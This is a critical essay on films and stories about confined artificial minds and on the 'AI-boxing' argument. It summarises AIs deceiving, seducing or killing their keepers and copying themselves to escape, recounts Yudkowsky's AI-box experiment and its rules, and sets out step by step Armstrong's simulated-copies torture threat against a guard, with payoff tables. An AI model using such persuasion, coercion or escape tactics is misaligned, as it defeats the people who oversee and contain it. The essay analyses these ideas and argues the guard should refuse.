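Nick electrocutes Alice, but in the manufacturer's laboratory her memory core begins copying itself to the company's servers. A second Alice wakes up, kills two employees and goes to the hospital to murder the family, while the first finds Nick in a bar. He tells her how special she is to him and, when she relaxes, tears out her core. Forbin's pretended affair fooled a computer that knew nothing about sex, but Nick exploits Alice's real desire for his love. The second Alice starts to open Maggie's chest, thinking that Nick might love her if she had Maggie's heart. Nick runs her over, and he and Maggie destroy her. Then an employee switches the laboratory's computers back on, and the copying resumes.

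### When an honest appeal is also useful

A skilled deceiver says whatever a victim would say, so a prisoner's plea for help is not good evidence of honesty. A prisoner can also be both victim and deceiver. In *Ex Machina*, Ava may be in real danger and still intend to leave her rescuer behind.

Caleb has evidence that Ava is in danger, and some of it doesn't come from her. Nathan tells him about the memory wipe, though Nathan wants to provoke him and may be exaggerating. The recordings on Nathan's computer are harder to dismiss. In one, an earlier robot repeatedly asks, "Why won't you let me out?" Caleb finds them while Nathan is unconscious, and Nathan's surprise at the end suggests that he didn't know Caleb had used the computer that night. The recordings are good evidence that Nathan imprisons robots that seem conscious. They aren't evidence about whether Ava loves Caleb, but he acts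 as if they showed that she does.

Some evidence suggests that Ava's feelings for Caleb are sincere. She is right that Nathan lied, she tells Caleb the truth about the power cuts, and she does go to the city intersection she said she wanted to see. But she asks whether he is single before she shows any romantic interest in him, and she has a strong motive to charm him. Scientific American suggests that her conversations turn seductive because she seems to know what will happen if she fails the test. Nathan's statements don't settle the question. He says after the third session that she isn't pretending to like Caleb and on the last day that she may be, and each answer suits his experiment at the time.

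Ava's decision to leave Caleb behind is the strongest evidence against her, but it isn't conclusive, because the film never gives her reason. She may have liked him and still thought it too risky to travel with a man who knew she was a machine and had come to judge her.

Maeve's appeal to the technicians is sincere. She believes that she wants to be free, and she remembers a guest killing her daughter. The technicians can also see that she keeps coming back dead. But she threatens them too, and her appeal is part of a plan by someone else, who tampered with her settings before the technicians changed them.

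Alice's sincerity is more dangerous. She is trying to make Nick happy, and in the bar she admits that she killed Monty to protect him. Her secrecy about the murder and her imitation of Maggie's voice show that she can deceive, but she does both for what she believes is Nick's good. Even if Nick could have read her mind on the night of the reset, he might have found only devotion, and he still wouldn't have known whether it was safe to remove her limits. In *Transcendence*, Evelyn can't even be sure that the voice asking for her help is her husband's.

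A gatekeeper needs to ask what the machine could do once free, and whether there is a way to help it without releasing it. Gemma finds one when she puts M3GAN in a small, harmless robot. Caleb has fewer choices. He can't use the telephone, the helicopter is coming in the morning, and the only other person he could consult is Nathan. Nathan wanted secrecy and a clean experiment, so Caleb, who is lonely, has to decide by himself.

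Ava has to judge an appeal only once, and she is better equipped to do it. She has told Caleb that she can tell when someone is lying. When Nathan finds her outside her room and orders her back in, she asks whether he will ever let her out if she obeys. He says yes, and she attacks him.

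## What did laboratory thrillers do with the plot after Ex Machina?

Between 2016 and 2020, three first-time directors made thrillers set almost entirely in one sealed place with an artificial mind inside it. In Luke Scott's *Morgan* (2016), the staff of a laboratory love the being they have locked up. In Federico D'Alessandro's *Tau* (2018), a computer guards a human prisoner. In Gavin Rothery's *Archive* (2020), a scientist lives with three robots and the stored voice of his dead wife, and learns too late that he is confined himself. Reviewers often compared *Morgan* and *Archive* with *Ex Machina*, also a directorial debut, but the dates make it a less likely model than the resemblances suggest.

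### The staff who love Morgan

Lee Weathers assesses risks for SynSect, a genetic-engineering company. It sends her to a rural site where eight scientists are raising Morgan, a five-year-old who looks like a teenage girl and is cleverer than any of them. Morgan has a living body and synthetic DNA, so she is a machine only in a loose sense. In Thrower's *Luke Scott talks his sci-fi thriller, Morgan*, Scott says she is "not a robot, or an android, or a clone". But SynSect designed her, owns her and keeps her in a glass cell. Weathers insists on calling her "it". Scott also calls her "it" in Front Row Features' *All in the Family*, but switches to "she" in his next sentence.

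Weathers has come because Morgan stabbed one of the scientists, Kathy Grieff, in the eye with a pen, angry that the staff had stopped letting her outside. They stopped after an outing on which she found a deer impaled on a branch and killed it to end its suffering. In Moviefone's *'Morgan' Director Luke Scott Reveals the Origins of His Creepy New Thriller*, Scott says he added the deer to Seth Owen's script. In an earlier version, hunters wounded the animal and Morgan fought them. The gentler version makes it harder to say what the staff should have done, because Morgan killed out of pity but was also alarmingly good at it.

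Most of the scientists think of Morgan as their child. Grieff defends her despite the injury. Amy Menser, a behavioural therapist, wants to resume the outings and promises her a trip to a beautiful lake. Lui Cheng, whom Morgan regards as her mother, is the most pessimistic. She ended the outings because she thought it cruel to show Morgan a world she could never join.

A psychologist, Alan Shapiro, then arrives to test Morgan. The staff ask him to stay outside the cell, but he goes in and taunts her until she kills him. Testing how a dangerous prisoner reacts to provocation is reasonable, but Shapiro does it with himself as the only person within her reach. The result also adds little to what the pen had already shown. Weathers decides that Morgan must die.

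The scientists refuse. They shoot Weathers with a tranquilliser dart, lock her in Morgan's cell and prepare to run away with Morgan, though she hasn't asked them to. Ava has to win Caleb over in a few conversations, but Morgan's guards have spent five years becoming attached to her, and their affection has the same effect as manipulation in other stories. They excuse her violence, turn against their employer and open the cell. Affection is also harder to guard against than a lie. A gatekeeper who catches a prisoner lying may change his mind, but Grieff already knows the worst about Morgan and still takes her side.

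Morgan, however, wakes from sedation believing that the scientists have betrayed her. She kills three of them, then kills Grieff and Cheng at the house, although all five had been about to set her free. Simon Ziegler, who leads the project with Cheng, kills himself without knowing about the murders. Morgan spares only Menser, whom she calls her one real friend, and forces her to go to the lake.

Weathers gets out of the cell and goes after Morgan with the nutritionist, Skip Vronsky. She fights Morgan on equal terms and is impaled on a branch, as the deer was, but survives and drowns her. Then she apologises to Menser and Vronsky and shoots them both. At SynSect, two executives agree that the affair proves that an earlier model, the L-4, is superior, and one of them reveals that Weathers is the L-4.

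The company's deception therefore matters more than anything Morgan does to her keepers. The company sent one of its products, Weathers, to judge another and let the staff think she was a colleague. The scientists had tried to make Morgan "more human" so that she would be more than a weapon, and this made her harder to control. Weathers is much less emotionally developed, and nobody at the site is tempted to run away with her. Her superior calls her perfect, the same word Scott used for Morgan in GamesRadar's *6 things you need to know about making a monster from Morgan*. In the last scene, in a diner, Weathers looks at her hands as Morgan did just before killing Shapiro, so the executives may have misjudged this model too.

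### Julia teaches her jailer

In *Tau*, a thief called Julia wakes in a cell with an implant in the back of her neck. Her kidnapper, Alex, is using it to record brain activity for an AI project. She wrecks his laboratory while trying to escape, and a robot called Aries kills the two other captives. Alex needs Julia's data for a deadline in two weeks, so he keeps her in his automated house and makes her solve puzzles. He goes to work each day and leaves her with Tau, the AI that runs the house and controls Aries.

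Tau is both the gatekeeper and a captive. Alex's programming forbids it to release Julia, and he punishes it by erasing its code and memories, which it feels as pain. It also knows almost nothing about people or the outside world. Its ignorance helps Alex because Tau has nothing to compare his orders with, but he leaves it locked in all day with Julia, who can answer its questions.

Moria Reviews describes Tau as "hungry for input". Julia has already bargained with Alex for clothes, food and some freedom to move around the house. Now she tells Tau about the outside world, and in return it tells her about the house and Alex's experiments. She gets into Alex's tablet and learns that ten earlier subjects have died.

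Alex finds Julia's fingerprint on the tablet, blames Tau for poor guarding and punishes it. Julia notices that Tau cannot watch her while it is being punished, and during a later punishment she hides a steak knife. Each punishment also gives Tau another reason to dislike Alex. When Alex comes home from a charity event, Julia pretends to seduce him and slashes him with the knife. Tau threatens to hurt Alex if he doesn't leave her alone, but Alex still controls Aries and makes it beat her.

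The next day Julia persuades Tau that Alex will kill her if she stays. Alex's rule against releasing her still binds Tau, but he didn't think of the ventilation, so Tau opens an air duct and lets her find her own way out. Julia hears Alex punishing Tau and turns back to save it, but Tau has forgotten her by the time she reaches it.

Julia starts talking to Tau because she needs its help, as Ava does with Caleb. Forbin also manipulates a machine jailer when he fools Colossus about human needs, but most of what Julia tells Tau is true, including the claim that persuades it, that removing the implant will kill her. Unlike Ava, who leaves Caleb trapped, Julia returns and gives up the escape she was bargaining for, which is good evidence that she has come to care about Tau.

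The film's screenwriter, Noga Landau, thought of Tau as a small child who becomes aware of the world and asks increasingly big questions. She told Thorson, in *How screenwriter Noga Landau took her contained sci-fi, Tau from film school*, that Julia "raises him in a way", and that Alex is like a parent who doesn't understand the remarkable child he has made. If we see Tau as a child, Julia is raising it as well as trading with it. She is also treating it unfairly, because she is teaching it to disobey a man who can hurt it, and she can't protect it.

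Alex straps Julia down to cut out the implant, but a small drone helps her break free. Alex had disconnected the drone from the house network while repairing Tau, so it still holds the old memories that he later erased from Tau. Isolation usually imprisons the machine in these stories, but here it has preserved part of Tau. Julia knocks Alex out, cuts off his hand with a bone saw and uses the hand on the house's sensors. AMELIA does much the same in *M3GAN 2.0* seven years later. Using the hand also triggers a self-destruct system. Falling masonry crushes Alex, and Julia gets out with the drone.

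Landau told Thorson that she wanted love to be the heroine's way out of a situation she couldn't escape by blowing up the house. The finished film uses both love and blowing up the house. The Daily Dot's *Gary Oldman plays a creepy AI in 'TAU,' a campy Netflix clunker* complains that D'Alessandro brings nothing to a worn trope, while Moria Reviews finds the premise intriguing. The premise is better than the bone saw would lead viewers to expect, because few films of this kind let a prisoner win over her guard by telling it the truth.

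### Three robots and a stored voice

*Archive* is set in 2038 in a secluded laboratory, where George Almore is working on robots. His wife, Jules, has died in a car accident, and a company called Archive has stored her mind in a machine that lets George talk to her by telephone for up to 200 hours. He plans to move her into a robot before the time runs out, and he hides this from his employer and from Archive.

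George has made three attempts. J1 and J2 are boxy machines that help around the laboratory. J1 can only make noises, while J2 can speak and has the mind of a sixteen-year-old. J3, the newest, looks human. Stacy Martin plays Jules and J3 and voices J2, so J2 has to watch George give a better body to somebody who sounds like her. Lee (2020), in *SXSW 2020*, recalls an exchange in which one character says the next machine will be different and another answers, "not different but better".

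J2 becomes jealous and increasingly unpredictable. Most machines in these stories can threaten their captors or have something their captors want, but George no longer needs J2 for his plan. She understands that she will never be more than she is, walks into a lake and destroys herself. In *The best sci-fi movie of 2020 was inspired by a computer meltdown*, Rothery told Francisco that he had set out to write about love but had written a story about replacement.

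Rothery gave J2 no face that could show feeling, and set himself the challenge of making viewers sympathize with her anyway. He told Kellerman that most of J2's performance comes from Theo James, who plays George. Viewers see George treat her as a person, and they supply her emotions themselves. Kellerman says the film made her cry for the robot. J2 isn't trying to manipulate anyone, but her effect on viewers shows how little a machine needs to do to be pitied if someone nearby already treats it as human.

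J3 is in danger too, because George intends to overwrite her mind with his wife's and hasn't told her. Archive's inspectors discover that he has tampered with their machine, and his employer fires him. When he ends his last call to Jules with "see you soon", J3 overhears and works out what he means. She is angry and frightened, then accepts her erasure, whereas Ava escapes a similar one in *Ex Machina*. Up to this point, the machines are the captives and George is the one who deceives them.

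George completes the transfer as security guards storm the laboratory. Then the guards vanish and everything goes quiet. The Archive machine rings with a call from Jules. J3, who should now be Jules, begs him not to answer, but he picks up and hears his wife and their daughter. George was the one who died in the accident. Jules survived, and the laboratory, the robots and the inspectors were a simulation inside his own archive, which has now run out of time. Jules and the girl say goodbye to him before his funeral.

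George is therefore an uploaded mind who has spent the film trying to rescue another one. The voice he took for a recording was presumably the living Jules calling her dead husband. Like Moriarty in Barclay's device and Grey at the end of *Upgrade*, he doesn't know that his world is simulated. Picard and STEM set out to fool their prisoners, but *Archive* has no such jailer. The company sells comfort to the bereaved, and George's confusion seems to be a side effect.

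The ending also makes J2 and J3 harder to judge. If they existed only in the simulation, George may have been grieving over and betraying parts of his own mind, or they may have been as conscious as he was, since he was simulated too. J3's plea not to answer the telephone fits either reading, because the call ends her world along with his. As a clue for a second viewing, Rothery has J2 look at a painting of a geisha, which is also the last thing George sees as his life flashes before his eyes.

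### Did these films come from Ex Machina?

*Morgan* and *Tau* both appeared on the Black List, an annual survey of well-liked unproduced screenplays, on 15 December 2014, the day before *Ex Machina* had its first screening in London. Neither writer could have seen Garland's film in a cinema before then. The entry for *Tau*, reproduced in Chino Kino (2014), already includes the main reversal, in which a captive sees that "her only hope of escape" is to turn the house's computer against its creator.

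| | *Morgan* | *Tau* | *Archive* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest date for the story | On the Black List in December 2014 | Landau wrote it at film school in 2014 | 2011, according to Rothery |
| Filming | From May 2015 | 2016 | From October 2018 |
| Release | September 2016 | June 2018, on Netflix | July 2020 |
| Budget | $8 million | No figure found | "Tiny", according to Rothery |
| Cinema takings | $8.8 million | Streaming release | $243,279, during the pandemic |
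| Rotten Tomatoes approval | 38% of 154 reviews | 27% of 11 reviews | 78% of 37 reviews |
| Metacritic score | 48 | 43 | 67 |

Many reviewers of *Morgan* assumed that *Ex Machina* had influenced it. Gelbart (2016), in *Film Review*, called the two films "not too dissimilar", and The Edge's review compared *Morgan*'s confined being with Ava and preferred Ava. Haydon (2016) wrote that *Morgan* was clearly an attempt to repeat *Ex Machina*'s critical and financial success. The timing makes that doubtful. *Morgan* had a director, a star and the backing of 20th Century Fox by 10 March 2015, when *Ex Machina* had been in British cinemas since January but had not yet opened in the United States, where it was released in April.

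Scott had seen *Ex Machina* by the time he promoted *Morgan*. He told Moviefone that he loved it but that its sexual motive made it closer to *Weird Science*, the 1985 comedy in which two boys make themselves a woman with a computer. He traced his own interest to *Loom*, his short film about a man who builds himself a partner, which rather weakens the contrast between *Morgan* and *Ex Machina*. He also said he hadn't changed Owen's script much. The scene most like *Ex Machina* is Shapiro's interview with Morgan, which Scott says was already in the script when he read it and drew him to the project. Garland's film could still have affected the sets or the acting, since shooting began after its release.

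*Archive* is a less certain case. Rothery says the idea came to him in 2011, when both of his computers failed on the same weekend and he began to imagine machines killing themselves out of spite. This became a story about an AI that wants to die as soon as it is conscious, and J2's death seems to be what remains of it. In *Writer/Director Gavin Rothery Discusses the Artificial Intelligence and Human Emotion of ARCHIVE* (Anderson, 2020), he says he worked out the story within a couple of months, then spent four years trying to get other writers to script it before he did so himself. He therefore wrote his own draft in about 2015 or later. James told Screen Rant that he received the script about three and a half years before the release, so it existed by early 2017. Rothery could easily have seen *Ex Machina* while he was writing.

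Rothery says in The Movie Elite's *Interview With 'Archive' Director Gavin Rothery* that the story had not changed since 2011. Yet he told Francisco that Jules being dead was originally the twist, and that he moved it to the beginning and looked for a better ending. Both statements may be true if he made the change in those first months, which would fit his comment to Borrowing Tape that he tends to work out early where a story is going. All of these accounts rely on his memory nine years later.

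Rothery names *The Shining* and *Inception* as influences. When Lee mentioned signs of *Blade Runner* and *Ghost in the Shell*, Rothery accepted them as a fan's tributes. James adds *Alien*, *Silent Running* and *Metropolis*. Neither man mentions *Ex Machina* in these interviews, but that is weak evidence against its influence, since a director promoting a film about an artificial woman in a remote laboratory has good reason not to bring up a famous film on the same subject.

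Critics compared *Archive* to *Ex Machina* and to other films. Kellerman saw the look of *Ex Machina* in it, along with *Bride of Frankenstein*, and HeyUGuys called it part *Ex Machina*, part *Blade Runner* and part *Her*. Below the Line grouped it with other films about artificial minds, including Caradog James's *The Machine*, an earlier film about an artificial woman. Liptak (2020) thought first of stories about bringing back the dead, such as *Replicas* and the *Black Mirror* episode "Be Right Back". That comparison fits George's motive better, because he builds the robots to get his wife back.

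Some of the resemblance comes from small budgets rather than borrowing. A story set in a locked laboratory needs only one main set and a small cast, which suits a first-time director. Rothery planned *Archive* around a single large set because he knew it was all he could afford. He told Below the Line that the crew had only enough money to light the part of the set they were filming, which is why the corridors behind the actors are gloomy.

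*Ex Machina* probably changed how people sold and reviewed these films more than it changed their plots. JoBlo's *Alien meets Ex Machina in the first trailer for Luke Scott's Morgan* made the comparison months before *Morgan* came out. The success of *Ex Machina* may also have made it easier to finance *Tau*, whose stars were announced in May 2016, but nobody involved says so in the interviews.

### New prisoners and fewer schemers

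These three films also leave out much of what makes *Ex Machina* work. None of their artificial minds seduces a gatekeeper; only Julia does that, with a knife hidden nearby. None of them carries out a long secret plan as Ava does, or follows a hidden script as Maeve does in *Westworld*. Morgan acts in anger, Tau has to learn that it might want something, and J2 gives up. The films spend little time on proving that a machine is conscious. Morgan's keepers and Julia soon take it for granted, and George is too preoccupied with his wife to ask.

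The writers dropped the scheming prisoner and put more of the blame on the people and companies in charge. SynSect treats the deaths at its laboratory as a product comparison. Alex builds a mind that feels pain, then uses pain to control it. George loves one woman so much that he doesn't notice what he is doing to two others who have her voice.

Rivalry between artificial minds also matters more in these thrillers than in most of the earlier stories. Ava takes skin and arms from older robots, but they have already been shut down. Weathers, an older model, kills the newer one and keeps her job. J2, also an older model, can see her replacement on the workbench.

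## Which stories were written to answer the AI-boxing argument?

A few writers have used stories about AIs escaping confinement to argue about real machines. *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stuart Armstrong's "The AI in a box boxes you" (2010) and the comic strip xkcd's *AI-Box Experiment* (2014) all deal directly with the AI-boxing argument. Max Tegmark, and later Yudkowsky with Nate Soares, included fictional AI takeovers in works of non-fiction. Max Harms's novel *Crystal Society* (2016) and Gwern Branwen's story about Clippy (2022) explore what a confined or newly trained machine might want. Greg Egan's *Crystal Nights* (2008) is also relevant to the argument, but nothing in it shows that Egan wrote it as a reply.

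### The argument and the experiment

The AI-boxing argument is that people cannot keep a machine much cleverer than themselves locked up and also talk to it. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the readers could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to set them free. Yudkowsky claimed that a machine with only a text channel could make its guard want to release it. People told him they would just keep saying no. In 2002 he played the machine in two typed conversations, and both people playing the guard let him out. He did not publish the transcripts.

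Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought physical confinement or built-in rules would let people use a superhuman machine safely. At Vinge's ratio of speeds, a confined machine would have nine and a half years to think while its guard spent five minutes typing a question. Vinge thought rules would fail because any strict enough to be safe would also make the machine less useful than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

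Vinge distinguished faster minds from better ones. He called a human mind running at high speed "weakly superhuman" and thought a better kind of mind would be stranger and harder to predict. He doubted that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would reach a human insight in a thousand years of dog life.

Vinge and Yudkowsky also describe different kinds of escape. In Vinge's account, the AI's masters follow advice that looks harmless and don't know they are helping it escape, whereas Yudkowsky's guard has come to want the AI free and releases it knowingly. The 2002 experiment tested only the second kind.

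The guards were Nathan Russell, in March 2002, and David McFadzean, in July. Yudkowsky promised to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they held out. Each guard had to keep talking for at least two hours. Yudkowsky told a mailing list that July that the second conversation ran to about four. He later wrote rules for anyone who wanted to repeat the test. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or trick the guard into typing the words of release. The AI wins only if the guard chooses to let it out, so it does not win if the guard merely accepts plans for a device that a real AI could use to escape. The guard may be illogical and drop out of character, as long as he keeps talking. In return, the AI's player decides the result of any imaginary test, so if he offers a cure for cancer, the cure works.

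In another message, Yudkowsky explained that he kept the conversations secret because readers would say, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." His worry is reasonable because a line that works on one person after three hours may look weak in a transcript. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from testing good objections to the result. They can't rule out, for example, that a guard gave in because he thought his defeat would make people take the danger seriously, a motive no real guard would have.

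People who were mainly curious later offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. RationalWiki's *AI-box experiment* quotes him as saying he stopped because he disliked "the person I turned into when I started to lose". The same article calls the secrecy contrary to the methods of science. A hostile summary on Pearltrees' *AI Box Experiments* says he beat his own followers and lost to outsiders. According to LessWrong's *AI boxing containment*, another experimenter, Corwin, ran 26 games without a time limit against people he had approached himself.

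Yudkowsky himself calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Five games are too few to show how often guards would give in, and a guard in a game knows that nobody will die if he loses. But the AI was played by a human, who had only a few hours. One fair win is still enough to answer the claim that provoked the experiment. Yudkowsky said its point was to show that people are wrong when they say they can't imagine anything that would convince them.

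A writer who wants to show a superhuman mind talking its way out of confinement has to write what it says without being superhuman, and readers can decide that those words wouldn't have worked on them. The experiment avoided this problem. The stories deal with it in different ways, and most leave out the conversation.

### Humanity as the prisoner

In *That Alien Message*, the prisoners are humans. Yudkowsky imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is as gifted as Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star a second, each by a factor of exactly 256. After about a month and a half the flickering stops, and scientists have slightly over four million bits of data. They work out that the bits form a grid, and suspect it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second grid arrives, showing that the objects have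 moved. By the third grid, physicists have worked out most of the laws of motion in that other universe.

Yudkowsky interrupts the story here to give its moral, which is about evidence, not boxes. He thinks even Einstein came nowhere near inferring all he could from what he saw. In his view, a good enough mind watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. In the story, the grids are frames of an alien video, and humanity has had a decade to think about each one.

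The story then turns to an escape. After thousands of years, the pictures show tentacled aliens trying to teach humanity the word "rock". People realise that their universe is a simulation on the aliens' computer, and that the aliens are rather stupid. Humanity begins planning how to persuade the aliens to let it out of the box, and pretends to be stupid too. A million years pass before the aliens explain how to answer. Most people sleep in frozen storage while nine geniuses at a time run the Earth.

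The rest takes three days of the aliens' time. In thirty minutes, the simulated humans learn alien psychology and persuade the aliens to provide an internet connection. They use stolen money to pay a stranger to follow instructions without knowing their purpose, which gives humanity tiny machines working for it in the aliens' world. Half a billion years have passed on Earth, so the humans are about sixty billion times faster than their captors. They had about three and a half million years to choose their words during the half-hour conversation.

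This story makes Vinge's argument much easier to feel by putting readers in the machine's position. They see what it is like to wait thousands of years for the guards to finish a gesture, and the idea that such guards could stay in control begins to look silly. Readers who imagine an AI in a box otherwise tend to picture something like a clever person answering questions at human speed, and wonder what it could say. The story also shows why a machine might be secretive without being wicked. The people on this Earth don't hate the aliens, but they hide what they can do because such powerful, foolish creatures might switch them off by accident.

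Yudkowsky writes that the aliens "never suspected a thing", but he ends the story without saying what humanity does next or what happens to the aliens. A reader who has been cheering for the prisoners may notice only afterwards that the aliens did nothing worse than underestimate them.

The story is weaker evidence about real machines than it feels. Yudkowsky stipulates that the captors are slow and dim. He describes the persuasion in a few words, as something people do "oh-so-carefully", and it succeeds. The human prisoners also share a goal and keep a secret for half a billion years without one of them warning the aliens, which no human society has come close to managing. He shows what would follow from an enormous advantage, but gives sceptics no reason to believe that any machine will have one. Arthur Frost adapted the story for an animated film in 2024, with Yudkowsky reviewing the text,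 so people were still using it to explain the argument sixteen years after it was published.

### The maker's fault

Egan published *Crystal Nights* in the magazine *Interzone* in April 2008, a month before Yudkowsky's story appeared. Both stories have simulated beings who think millions of times faster than their keepers. But Egan tells his from the keeper's point of view and focuses on whether the keeper's conduct is moral.

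Daniel Cliff is a billionaire who made his first fortune from a social network for children under three. He owns a secret crystal processor, far faster than any other computer, and wants to use it to evolve a conscious AI. He tries to hire a researcher, Julie Dehghani, who turns him down at once. She tells him that evolution works by failure and death, and that nobody has the right to put thinking creatures through it on purpose. Daniel answers that someone worse will do it if he doesn't. She asks how his project would stop them, and he has no good reply.

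Daniel hires Lucien Crace instead, and they fill a simulated world called Sapphire with crab-like animals, the Phites. When a useful trait appears, Daniel keeps the few thousand animals that have it and erases ten million others. To push the survivors towards language he starves them, and hundreds of millions of tribes die. After they begin to talk, he finds "grief" in an index of their conversations, and he abolishes death that night. He can afford one or two more crystals, but at the current birth rate the Phites would soon fill them, so he abolishes birth as well. The Phites keep trying to shape children, but the children never come alive. Software that Lucien calls the Thought Police suppresses their laments and spreads the ideas Daniel wants.

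Eventually the Phites improve their own brains, and the software cannot interpret their new language. Daniel appears to one of them, Primo, and asks him to be his informant. He says he gave the Phites life and needs allies for a coming war. They must build a better computer, he says, and then raise him up in turn. Primo thinks Daniel was badly prepared, and asks why Daniel could not have left the job to his grandchildren. When Primo does not answer the final request, Daniel asks, "How can you refuse me?"

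Daniel himself gives the Phites the means to escape. He puts a black monolith on Sapphire's moon that lets them control a small laboratory in the real world, because they can't build him anything without one. Within a day they have caught up with human physics. Instead of trying to copy themselves out along the data link, which Daniel has made impossible, they create a tiny new universe, pull the crystals into it with themselves inside, and vanish. The blast burns Daniel over most of his body. In hospital, he is convinced that Primo betrayed him, and the story ends with him dreaming of a universe of his own and the workers he will need for it.

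In the story, as in Vinge's argument, a confined mind is useful only if something comes out of the box, and whatever comes out may be a way of escape. Daniel could have kept the Phites in for ever if he had wanted nothing from them. But hardly anyone manipulates him. The Phites never plead or flatter, and Primo's reports are vague, perhaps because he doesn't understand the physicists or because he has sided against Daniel. Daniel deceives himself by assuming that creatures he starved and sterilised would be grateful.

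Egan also makes fun of the people who worry about such things. Julie jokes that the modern version of Pascal's wager is flattering every transhumanist in case one of them becomes God. When Lucien resigns, he tells Daniel that he never believed in the war and took the job for the money. The Phites harm no one except Daniel, who was in the lift when they left. Unlike Yudkowsky's prisoners, who want to act on the outside world, they want to get away from it. If a real machine wanted only to get away, the boxing argument would still be true, but losing the machine would be much less frightening.

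Karen Burnham, one of the critics in Vector's *BSFA nominee*, thought the story covered enough ground for ten stories. She also doubted that a man who kept his technology secret would have become so rich. Her doubt is fair, though Daniel made his first billion before he owned the crystal.

### A threat to the guard

Unlike Yudkowsky, Armstrong prints what the machine says. In his story, posted on the forum LessWrong on 2 February 2010, a guard called Dave has talked to a confined AI for 23 seconds in total and is leaving for a snack when it makes a last attempt. If Dave doesn't let it out, it says, it will create "several million perfect conscious copies of you" (as reproduced on Pearltrees) and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that it will put every copy in the situation Dave was in five minutes earlier, and torture only those that refuse to release it. Then it asks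 how certain he is that he is outside the box.

The threat works as an argument in five steps:

1. The AI can run millions of conscious copies of Dave, each of whom remembers his life and believes he is the real guard.
2. It will torture any copy who refuses to let it out.
3. Nothing Dave can see or remember tells him whether he is the original.
4. There are millions of copies and one original, so Dave is almost certainly a copy.
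5. If he refuses, he should therefore expect torture, so he ought to release the AI.

Step four is sound if the first three are. With three million copies, Dave's chance of being the original is about one in three million. What he risks depends on who he is:

| | If he refuses | If he releases the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dave is the original | He is safe, and the AI stays in the box | The AI is free |
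| Dave is a copy | The AI tortures him | Nothing happens outside, and he is safe if the AI keeps its word |

A selfish Dave looks at the bottom row, where he probably is, and gives in. A Dave who cares about other people has to weigh the top row as well. If there are *n* copies, torturing one does harm *T*, and releasing the AI does harm *L*, then refusing causes *T* with probability *n*/(*n* + 1) and releasing causes *L* with probability 1/(*n* + 1), so he should release it only if *nT* is greater than *L*. He reaches the same comparison if he thinks of himself as choosing for all the Daves at once, because refusing then means *n* tortures and releasing means one freed AI. If he expects the AI to kill eight billion people and there are three million copies, he should refuse unless he thinks a thousand years of torture is worse than about 2,700 deaths. Some people would think so, and the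 AI can always promise more copies, so this calculation alone can't be relied on to keep the AI confined.

The earlier steps are much easier to attack. Twenty-three seconds of typed conversation cannot contain a man's memories, so the AI could not make perfect copies of Dave unless somebody had given it a scan of his brain. It would also have to simulate three billion years of experience on whatever hardware is in the box. A copy might have false beliefs about that hardware, just as Picard could check Moriarty's story only with instruments that Moriarty controlled. But if Dave doubts everything he knows, he has no particular reason to trust the AI's claim.

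The philosopher Adam Elga had published a similar puzzle in 2004, in "Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief". Dr Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr Evil should consider himself equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and so should surrender. Dr Evil knows the duplicate exists, whereas Dave has only been told so by a machine that will say anything to get out, so his position is closer to that of someone who worries that life is a dream.

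Dave can also ask why the AI would carry out the threat. After he has refused, torture uses up computing power and gains nothing. The AI might have bound itself in advance to do it anyway, but a machine that can copy Dave well enough to frighten him can also predict what he will do. If he would switch off any machine that threatens him, it will not make the threat. But a machine might also bind itself to threaten everybody, whether or not they would give in, and then both sides lose. Philosophers who study threats don't agree on who should back down when each side can commit first.

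Dave should still refuse. The threat is probably a bluff, and if it isn't, the AI is willing to torture millions of people to get its way, which is a good reason not to give it more power. He also has no reason to expect mercy if he obeys, because the AI won't need his copies once it is free.

In the terms used for the other stories, this is coercion, and it shows that an AI can threaten its captor through text as easily as it can plead with him. The response to the post also bore out Yudkowsky's fear about transcripts, since many of the hundreds of comments came from readers who said they would simply have pressed the reset button. Vice later brought the idea to a wider audience in *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation*. Unlike Dave, a reader at home has time to look for the flaw, but a guard could prepare by reading the post before his shift.

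### A machine that likes its box

In Randall Munroe's web comic xkcd, a stick figure called Cueball shows Black Hat, a character who enjoys causing trouble, a box labeled as containing a superintelligent AI that nobody should let out. Cueball explains that the AI could convince anyone of anything, so it can always talk its way out. "Cool. Let's open it," says Black Hat, and he shakes the AI out of the box. The AI, a small glowing star, says that it liked the box and wants to go back. Black Hat refuses. The AI then fills the panel with blinding light and demands, in enormous capitals, to be put back, and he hurries to do it.

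Munroe's first joke is about the guard. The 2002 experiment assumes a guard who is determined to resist, but a careless or malicious one would open the box without any conversation. Yudkowsky's rules deliberately exclude this possibility, though they mention that a real AI might escape through a night janitor with a mobile phone. For anybody running a laboratory, people like this may be a bigger concern than the philosophical argument.

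The second joke is about whether the AI wants to leave. The boxing argument assumes that it does, usually because freedom would help with almost any goal. The fan-written explain xkcd page *1450* points out that some researchers have proposed AIs whose goal includes staying in the box and answering questions. They would still have to make sure that the AI had that goal, and an AI that wanted to escape would have a good reason to say it liked the box.

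The comic replaces the unwritable speech with a bright light. A commenter on explain xkcd remarked that Munroe had no superintelligent argument to put in the strip and that glowing effects are shorthand for a miracle. Another objected that the AI had frightened Black Hat rather than persuaded him. In the comic's hover text, Munroe mocks Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. He claims to be working on an AI that will torment everybody who failed to make fun of the people who took the idea seriously.

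### Several minds, a widower and no guard at all

Harms's *Crystal Society* is told from the machine's point of view. Several artificial minds share the body of Socrates, a robot owned by a university laboratory in Rome. Each mind has a single goal, such as knowledge, safety or more power to act, and they bargain with each other over what Socrates does next. The narrator, Face, wants humans to know and admire it.

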